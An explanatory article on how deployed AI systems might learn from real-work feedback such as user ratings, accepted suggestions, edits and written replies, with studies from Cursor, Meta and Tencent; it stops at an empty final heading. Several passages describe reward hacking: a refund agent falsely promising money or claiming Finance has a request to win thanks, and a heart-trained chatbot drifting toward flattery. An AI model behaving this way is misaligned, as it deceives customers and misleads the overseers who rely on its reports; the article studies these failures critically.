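# Where AI systems could get feedback to learn from while doing real work

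## What a deployed model needs in order to learn from its work

On-the-job learning is lasting improvement that an AI system gains from the work it does after release. Human workers routinely improve this way, as when a clerk gets better at handling refunds over the first year, but most AI systems do not. They run on large language models, programs that use billions of numbers called weights to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed once a model is in use. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, still described deployed models as largely static.

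Real work produces plenty of feedback. Customers reply, supervisors correct drafts, software tests pass or fail, and sales go up or down. Each is a learning signal, meaning information that arrives after a model acts and can improve its later actions. How much a model could gain from these signals depends on their quality and on whether anyone has built a way to feed them back into the system.

### Why most models stay as they were on release

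Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen version and then deploy it, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes. User feedback can still change the weights, but slowly, because the company first collects it and then trains, tests and releases a new version. Between releases, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

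Models can adapt to what the current session contains, such as instructions, examples or corrections, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as that text remains in the model's input. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who writes a paper with a model's help and must paste the whole paper back in before starting on a sequel. Memory features reduce the problem by saving notes in a separate store and returning them to the input later. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

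Developers have reasons to freeze a deployed model's weights. Training on new material can damage what the model could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Experts disagree about how serious this still is. Transformer calls it as inevitable as ever, while Infinite Faculty argues that larger models and broad initial training have much reduced it, and points to the expense of updating weights often or separately for each user. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) sees the main drawback of updating as the loss of valid documentation, because a released model's test reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights and no longer describe the model once those weights change.

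In a widely read piece from June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, complained that AI models don't improve with use. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help with production work such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. He was more troubled that they stayed at five. "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box," he wrote, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked.

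Patel compares prompting a language model to teaching a child the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who would have to play Charlie Parker from them. Patel thinks no instructions would be good enough. He had also watched a model pick up his taste halfway through an essay they were writing together and lose it when the session ended. He expects AI's value to jump once someone solves this problem, though the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, thought that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks.

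Notes work better than the saxophone comparison suggests when the model needs to learn a rule. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a customer-service agent for a simulated bank a note-storage system made by their employer, The Memory Company. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times with its weights frozen. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote down one rule for what to do in that situation. The average success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0% with Mistral Large, and from 24.8% to 39.7% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

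Nearly all of that gain came from repeated tasks. When agents met the later tasks for the first time, those with notes did about as well as those without, even though the store already held rules from most of the earlier tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer Patel's point, since his editors carry their skill from one video to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests for this kind of carry-over. Each of its six domains has a hidden regularity that a model cannot know from training, so only good use of earlier experience raises the score. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) put eleven leading model variants through a fixed sequence of tasks with frozen weights and saved notes, and concluded that lasting learning remains a key challenge.

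### The learning loop

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can look up an order or issue a payment as well as write. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests similar agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customer. For the refund agent to improve through its own work, four things have to happen.

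1. The agent acts. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked; the agent finds the order, checks the shop's policy and either pays or refuses. One complete run, from request to result, is an attempt.
2. Something reveals how it went: a reply, a complaint, an entry in the accounts.
3. A person or a program turns that into a score (correct refund, 1; wrong refund, 0) or into a lesson (if the customer paid by gift card, refund the gift card).
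4. The system keeps the result, either as a note for future sessions or as a change to the weights.

Most deployments stop after step 2. Tablan and colleagues observe that agents encounter something they could learn from in every episode but discard nearly all of it.

A score used in training is a reward. Reinforcement learning lets a model make many attempts, then adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely. No one has to show the model a right answer. The method's weak point is credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions caused the result. If a conversation of thirty steps gets a 0, the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

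Self-distillation starts from a lesson instead of a score. It trains a model to act without some extra information as it would act with it. The same model serves as teacher and student: the teacher version sees the request plus, say, an expert's worked example, and the student version sees the request alone. The student writes an answer, and each word of it receives a score of its own,

log [ P(word | request, extra information) / P(word | request) ],

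where both probabilities also take account of the words before it. Training makes a word more likely where the score is positive and less likely where it is negative.

The method depends on how good the teacher is. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* with a test of choosing the right software tool. Their small model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when shown an expert example. A perfect score is less surprising when the example contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found the reasoning sound in each. A user's complaint can replace the expert example. In a case from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the user asks for a yes or no, gets something else and repeats the instruction. Training then makes the model less likely to use the words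 it would have avoided if it had seen the complaint first.

A wrong lesson is easier to remove from a model's notes than from its weights. An operator can delete a bad note, but Oxford AIGI points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights.

### Five properties of a learning signal

The shop has five possible feedback signals: the customer's thanks, a supervisor's correction, the refund record in the database, the agent's own review of its work, and whether the customer buys again next quarter. They differ in how often and how late they arrive, how much information they carry, how often they are wrong, and how easily the agent can game them.

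The most obvious needs are that feedback come often and soon after the work. If a supervisor reads one conversation in 200, the other 199 get no correction. If the feedback is a customer's purchase three months later, the agent will have handled thousands of other requests by then, and the customer will have had many other reasons to return or stay away.

In two experiments, models learned more when feedback told them more than whether they had succeeded. In the bank experiment, Mistral Large was also tested with only a one-bit verdict, correct or incorrect, after each attempt. Its average success rate was 10.3%, against 17.0% with full corrections. The verdict mostly helped the agent retain solutions it could find by itself. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without notes, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*,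 found a similar gap when training updated the model's weights. Training on a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat training on a pass-or-fail reward by 16 percentage points. It also beat training on the reference solution by 5 points, so it helps when feedback shows where the model went wrong.

Errors are harder to see, because a feedback signal can be accurate about one thing and misleading about another. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a simulated customer who returns a tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The agent agreed to the request, but a separate rule-checking layer stopped the payment. Without that layer, the customer might well have thanked the agent for a refund that broke the policy.

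Checking the database looks safer but can still miss mistakes. In *τ-bench*, annotators decide in advance which final database state is correct, and a program compares the agent's result with it. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules. In a working shop, there is also no correct final state written down beforehand. The shop's record shows that $40 went to a certain card on a certain day, but not whether the kettle was cracked.

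When training rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result the shop wants, an agent can learn to raise the reward without producing that result. This is called reward hacking, and a refund agent has easy opportunities to do it. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. Refunds above the limit need the finance department's approval, and no approval exists. The wrong replies promise the money anyway or claim that Finance already has the request. Either reply would probably please the customer for a day or two, so an agent rewarded for customers' thanks would get its reward before the customer learned the truth.

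For a typical shop, a reasonable guess at how the five signals compare is as follows.

| Signal | How often it arrives | How late | How much information | How often wrong | How easily gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's thanks | Some conversations; many customers just leave | Minutes | Little: pleased or not | Often; the customer may not know the policy or see the payment yet | Very easily, by promising too much |
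| Supervisor's correction | Rarely | Hours to days | Much: the right action, often with the reason | Seldom | With effort, by hiding mistakes from the reviewer |
| Refund record | Every case | Seconds | Amount, date and payment method, without the reasons | Seldom about the payment; it cannot show whether the claim was true | Less easily, though a correct entry can sit beside a false message |
| Agent's own review | Every case, if the shop pays for the computing | Seconds | Potentially much | Often; the review can repeat the error in the work | Easily, if training rewards a favourable review |
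| Repeat purchase | Once per customer, as a yes or no | Up to three months | Almost none about any one conversation | Often; price and need matter more | Slowly, by being too generous |

None of the five rows is good in every column. The supervisor's correction comes closest, but it is the scarcest because it takes a person's time.

### The case for never switching learning off

Some deployed systems already have a signal good enough to learn from continuously. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this measurable deployment, in which a system is too limited to find the best possible way of acting but keeps receiving a reward that evaluates its actions after release. They argue that such a system should never stop learning. A refund agent, for example, never reaches the point where more experience would not improve it, as a checkers program does once it has solved the game.

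As part of its argument, the paper lists four ways the world changes after a system is released. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a lenient refund agent attracts more doubtful claims. Conditions change for outside reasons, as they do in the weeks after Christmas. The operator's goals change too; a new manager may want fewer refunds and more exchanges. And cases come up that training never covered. A frozen system gets worse as these changes build up, until someone notices and retrains it, and then the decline starts again.

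Two commercial systems have learned from their work. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether they accept its suggestions, repeating data collection and training every one and a half to two hours. An updated model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to riders learn from live results in 2021 and credited it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both systems make huge numbers of short decisions and quickly get feedback on each, which makes learning easier than it would be at a refund desk.

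Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that rewards may be sparse, late or impossible to observe by limiting their claim to cases where a signal exists and can be trusted. But they are too quick to count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. A company can record all three accurately and still learn the wrong lesson from them, as the refund desk can from an accurate count of thank-yous.

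They also respond to the worry that a system which keeps changing is less safe than one that has passed its tests, arguing that frozen systems also degrade or need people to step in. That is a fair reason to keep updating, but it does not show that the updated system remains safe. Oxford AIGI describes how one might drift without anyone attacking it. Users who push back against a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate request, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. At the refund desk, the same drift would cost money within weeks. Behdin and colleagues recommend precautions that include constant monitoring and a fallback version. Lyft went further and alternated between matching policies in live operation to compare their effects before the global launch. A shop could test its refund agent that way if it had a measure of good refund handling that it trusted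 more than the customer's thanks.

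## Ratings, accepted suggestions and edits as rewards

People who use an AI system reveal a lot about the quality of its work even without giving written feedback. A few click a thumbs-up or a heart. Many more accept or ignore a suggestion, and later keep, edit or delete the result. Software can record each of these reactions and convert it into a reward.

The rule for converting user actions into rewards can be very simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one for a free tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion and counts as a success. Any other action, or no action for ten seconds, counts as a failure. The rule therefore records a failure even when a programmer reads a long suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it.

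### Learning when to suggest nothing

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained two models on reactions like these. The published results are from before the editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained its reward in September 2025 with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

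0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward learns when to stay silent as well as what to suggest, and nobody has to build a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, did have such a filter in 2022, which hid any suggestion with a score below 15%.

The same formula can favor trivial suggestions over more useful ones. A closing bracket that programmers accept 99% of the time gets an average reward of 0.74. A twenty-line function with a 40% chance of being accepted gets only 0.15, though it might save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward also takes the size of a suggestion into account, which should help.

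After this training, programmers saw 21% fewer suggestions and their acceptance rate rose by 28%. These changes nearly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted suggestions. This helps, because a bad suggestion breaks a programmer's concentration, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to write better code.

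### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's other model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Its main training takes place in simulated programming environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they added training on real use. Each cycle of this training has five steps.

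1. Programmers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of this use. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. Software turns the programmers' reactions into rewards.
3. A training program works out how to change the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
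5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The hurry comes from the way reinforcement learning calculates an update. In the method that Cursor describes for Tab, the policy gradient, the update follows the average of

reward × gradient of log P(action | situation),

where the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The average has to run over actions that the current model takes. Once the weights change, the old reactions belong to a slightly different model. They include verdicts on suggestions that the new version would no longer make, and none on suggestions that it has only begun to make. Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own current attempts and not from those of an older version. By Jackson and colleagues' account, the five-hour cycle keeps Composer's data fully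 or almost on-policy, while older data would make it easier to push a habit past the point where it helps.

Fresh data are still noisy. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code for lack of time to fix it. Each request also gets only one answer and one reaction. RLinf points out that this rules out GRPO, a popular training method in which a model answers the same request several times and learns from the differences in score. Cursor therefore needs large batches to average out the noise. In RLinf's own trial, learning from one answer at a time raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the scores came from a language model rather than users, which avoided much of this noise.

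Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions (an A/B test). The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and the post gives neither the starting rates nor the number of users. The first two measures also closely resemble the reactions that Composer trains on, and the shorter wait may explain some of the increase in satisfaction.

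Small gains also take many conversations to detect. If 10% of conversations had contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 140,000 conversations with each version. A refund desk with 300 conversations a day would need about two and a half years to collect both sets.

### What an edit adds

An edit gives more information than a rating. Suppose the refund agent drafts a message that promises $40 "to your Mastercard", and a supervisor changes this to "to your gift card". The edit shows which words were wrong and what they should have been, while a thumbs-down would have shown only that something was wrong.

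Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, get three kinds of training material from each edit. The final text is an example to imitate. The amount of editing is a cost, which works as a negative reward. And the versions before and after the edit form a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same request of which a person prefers one. Training on preference pairs increases

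log [ P_new(after) / P_old(after) ] − log [ P_new(before) / P_old(before) ],

where P_old is the probability that the model gave to a text at the start and P_new is its probability now. The user's version becomes more likely relative to the model's own.

Imitating the edited texts should work well if users fix everything. If they fix only part of a text, preference pairs should work better than imitation, because a partly corrected draft is still better than the original. Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model that simulated users with hidden tastes, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". Some users corrected every departure from their tastes, and others corrected only a few. After training on the edits, a small model wrote new texts for a user who corrected every departure. The table shows how much that user changed, as a fraction of the text's length, so lower is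 better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, training a model to imitate partial editors' summaries achieved almost nothing, and training it on preference pairs from those editors did better. But preference pairs from thorough editors made the summaries worse than no training. Combining the methods worked very well for summaries but did nothing for emails from partial editors. Misra and colleagues therefore keep several trained versions and use a program to find which one users edit least. This approach had the best worst-case result across the four settings.

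Edits can also improve a system without any change to its weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues had a language model write down a preference that would explain each edit, such as a liking for bullet points. For each new request, the agent followed the notes from the most similar earlier requests. Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, the best versions cut total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

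The agent had to keep the notes tied to the kind of document they came from. When it instead wrote a single description of the user's taste and applied it everywhere, its summaries needed more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing. People want different things in a note to a friend and a report to a manager, and an edit by itself doesn't show how widely the preference behind it applies.

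*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) moved from simulated users to programmers at Tencent Cloud. Its model suggests code to fill a gap at the cursor, between the existing text on either side. The software tracks this gap while the programmer works there. When the programmer opens another file or changes the text at its edges, the software saves the code now in the gap and treats it as the right answer to the original request, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, changed it, or ignored it and typed something else. A rejected suggestion earns a reward of −0.25 in Cursor's simplified example, but in Echo it produces a complete correction.

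The saved code needs cleaning before training. A language model trims it to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and examples that don't fit their surroundings. About one training example in eleven is deliberately empty, so that the model being trained also learns when to suggest nothing. Echo then trains the model to imitate the final versions, without using preference pairs.

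The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests Tencent's 10,000 daily users made in one day. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the trained model's rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for its predecessor. The share of all code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. As with Cursor Tab, programmers rejected fewer suggestions but didn't have the AI write much more of their code.

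Some of the rise in acceptance may have little to do with better code. Dong and colleagues trimmed the examples to a length that a programmer can check in seconds, and short suggestions are easier to accept. They also kept revising the data processing during the five months, so comparing the first month with the last doesn't isolate the effect of the edits. The gain among outside users is better evidence that the model learned more than one company's habits.

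### Hearts as a reward

Ratings worked well in an early experiment where people gave them freely. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023), users gave yes-or-no ratings while they watched an agent carry out their instructions. Over thousands of interactions, the agent's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points.

Users of an ordinary chatbot give feedback much less often. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that people put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. At that rate, a refund desk that sends 1,000 messages a day would get one heart a day. Han and colleagues got around the shortage by training a second model to predict how likely a message was to receive a heart. Its training set contained 100,000 messages with hearts, which would take about 100 million messages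 to collect. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the best predicted score. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements, limited how much the hearts could influence the chatbot.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score closely tracked the rate at which users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. In an A/B test, a version that put a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Per million prompts, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 and 1,280, respectively. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from under 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same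 person.

As hearts increased, helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one, and safety scores fell too. The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone, which is close to flattery. Hearts increased mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention, which Meta wants. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That may only be because people who enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and come back, so training a chatbot to collect hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

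### Silent users and half-hearted acceptance

Meta labeled every message without a heart as a failure in the training set for its prediction model. Most of those messages had no heart simply because the user didn't click, and many of those users had got what they needed. Hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to say goodbye. This is selection bias, meaning that the cases with feedback differ systematically from those without it. Collecting more hearts would make the predictions more precise but no more representative.

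The bias made the prediction model poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped.

Learning from whether users accept or ignore suggestions avoids part of this problem, because everyone who sees a suggestion does one or the other. But programmers who find the suggestions useless can switch them off, and the data then lacks the rejections they would have made. Suggestions that the model withholds get no reaction either. If the model wrongly learns not to make suggestions in some situation, training can correct this only if it still occasionally makes them there.

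Users may also accept flawed output because fixing it isn't worth the effort. A programmer will leave a clumsy function alone if repairing it would take two minutes and they expect it to cause only one minute of trouble. Training then counts the function as a success. Editing took no effort for the simulated users in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so real users' edits probably reveal less than theirs did.

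Waiting longer before scoring helps somewhat. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's code that remains in the project after fixed intervals. This reflects faults that a programmer discovers a day later, but not faults in code that nobody looks at again. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 sets of changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proposed to software projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, but the paper leaves open whether acceptance at that rate leads to lasting quality or to problems that build up over months.

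Edits have the same defect as acceptance, because people stop editing when the result is good enough for now. Dong and colleagues concede that a programmer's final version may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround, and they expect this to matter more as models improve. A better model makes smaller mistakes, which users have less reason to correct.

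## Users' written corrections and follow-up messages

Like an edit, a user's written reply can show what was wrong with an answer and where, which a low rating cannot. Suppose a user tells a chatbot "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and it replies "YES, water is wet." If the user then writes "I said YES or NO only", the fault is clearly in the format and begins after the first word. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much of such a message they keep, from the whole critique down to a single number.

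Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much less useful feedback becomes as it gets vaguer. They had Google's model Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini and a second model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the answers, either without feedback or with one of three simulated user messages. The table shows how often the models repaired the planted error.

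| Simulated message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (much smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped, and helped the weaker model most. Gemini found most of the errors by itself, so better models may need less help from users with mistakes of this kind, though they will still need that help to learn what users prefer.

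Written reactions are also far more common than ratings such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in a sample of real conversations. In 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. The paper defined feedback broadly, to include rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail. Praise was rare. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically, and GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of it.

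### Rescoring an answer with the reply in view

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a self-distillation method that uses whatever the user writes after an answer, so nobody has to pick out the feedback, rate the answer or write a better one.

1. The model answers, and the system records how probable each token was.
2. The user replies.
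3. The system adds the reply to the original request, with a note that this is a future message which should guide the answer. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer, without writing a new one.
4. The change in each token's log-probability becomes its training signal.

This signal, called the token's advantage, is the usual self-distillation score with the user's reply as the extra information:

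A_i = log P(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log P(y_i | x, y_<i).

Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, y is the model's answer, y_i is the i-th token of that answer, y_<i is all the tokens before it, and o is the user's reply. P is the probability that the model gives to the token with its current weights. Training then uses the policy gradient, as Cursor does for Tab. Each token is an action, and its reward is A_i, which is treated as a fixed number. Training adjusts P(y_i | x, y_<i), which leaves out the reply o, because the model has to learn to give a good answer before the user complains.

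The table works through the YES/NO example. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

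The comma gets almost all of the penalty, because that is where the model continued when it should have stopped. The later words get little, because "wet" is the obvious way to continue "YES, water is" whether or not the user has complained. Making the comma less likely raises the probability of the alternatives, including the token that ends the answer. A thumbs-down scored as −1 would have made all six tokens less likely, including the correct "YES".

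Training on a reference solution has a similar drawback. Kara and Ersoy point out that it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, because another writer would have phrased them differently.

Replies unrelated to the answer usually produce little training signal. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, the user asked the model to rewrite a draft email in a formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. When the user instead followed an email draft with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout.

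The method assumes that the model can already use the user's reply correctly. If a user writes "that's wrong" and the model doesn't know the right answer, rescoring can't supply it. The model must also read the reply as guidance, not as a clue to what it said before. A user would be unlikely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a bare "YES", so the complaint is good evidence that the answer was wordy. A model that reasoned this way would make the wordy answer more likely. The paper's theoretical argument, which links the advantage to the user's unstated reward, treats the model as this kind of Bayesian reasoner. The paper calls this assumption idealised, and its experiments support the method better than the derivation does.

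### Results with real and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations from a curated part of WildChat, which contained some 50,000 user replies. The table gives scores on three of their benchmarks before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions. The third column covers the difficult mathematics and coding requests in ArenaHard.

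| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained by imitation | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Only Qwen3-4B's gain on AlpacaEval is large. The same model also had the only decline of more than 0.1 points, which was on the hard prompts. The largest improvement on IFEval was 1.3 points, or seven of its 541 prompts.

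The gains seem to come from the users' replies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the users were complaining about other models' mistakes. A deployed model would learn from complaints about its own mistakes, which should suit the method better. Curation also mattered, since Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts when trained on a random sample of WildChat.

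The method adapted much faster to a single user, but these users were simulated. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners, and it also judged the results. It preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. In a harder test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn and kept the earlier ones.

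Real users give less helpful feedback than simulated ones. The simulated users were told to comment briefly on each answer and only on the qualities they cared about, and the judge ignored factual accuracy. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether feedback was relevant and specific, gave information about the fault, and could be acted on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real feedback. Some real users also hide their dissatisfaction or don't know that an answer is wrong.

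### Conflicting evidence from real conversations

Li and colleagues also retested self-distillation from user replies on 15,000 pieces of real feedback, and it made both of their models worse on all four measures. Qwen3-8B fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval. This is hard to reconcile with the March results, which used the same model and also took feedback from WildChat. However, Li and colleagues selected different conversations and trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. They were also testing a rival to their own method, though they kept its original learning rate and number of passes through the data. The small gains for Qwen3-8B seem uncertain until someone repeats both experiments side by side.

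Liu and colleagues had already found, using a different method, that user feedback is a noisy learning signal. They took conversations in which the user was dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone. They trained two older 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case to 31.8, compared with 51.7 without the complaints.

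One explanation they offer is that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Praise was also flawed as feedback, because some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the evaluation was at fault. In real conversations, seeing the user's feedback raised the share of answers that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Yet an AI judge that compared the answers without seeing the feedback tended to choose the ones written without feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. In another test, a model acting as judge was less accurate on problems it had failed to fix on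 its own. Judges also seemed to favour improvements in style.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' result, because an AI judge scored their benchmarks, but doesn't overturn it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions within a conversation and didn't train any model. They used another AI to decide whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations that AI agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Biased judges also can't explain why Li and colleagues' models did worse on IFEval, because a program scores that benchmark.

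Agents that use tools add two more difficulties, according to Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory sells software for learning from production use. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), he said that training a 120-billion-parameter model became unstable on tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls. The version of the model that sees the hint would have taken a different route from early on, so at every step it pushes the other version to turn back. The trained model ends up hesitating, using "wait" and "but" more and more. Trajectory gives less weight to steps where the two versions disagree strongly.

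The other difficulty is that a reply can contain facts the agent could not have known when it answered. If a customer tells the refund agent "I paid by gift card", rescoring favours an answer that mentions a gift card from the start. The agent could learn to assume customers paid by gift card instead of looking up the order. Malde's remedy is to have a language model rewrite the hint before training. In his example, a note that a user's login token has expired becomes advice to search the logs.

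### How far one user's correction should reach

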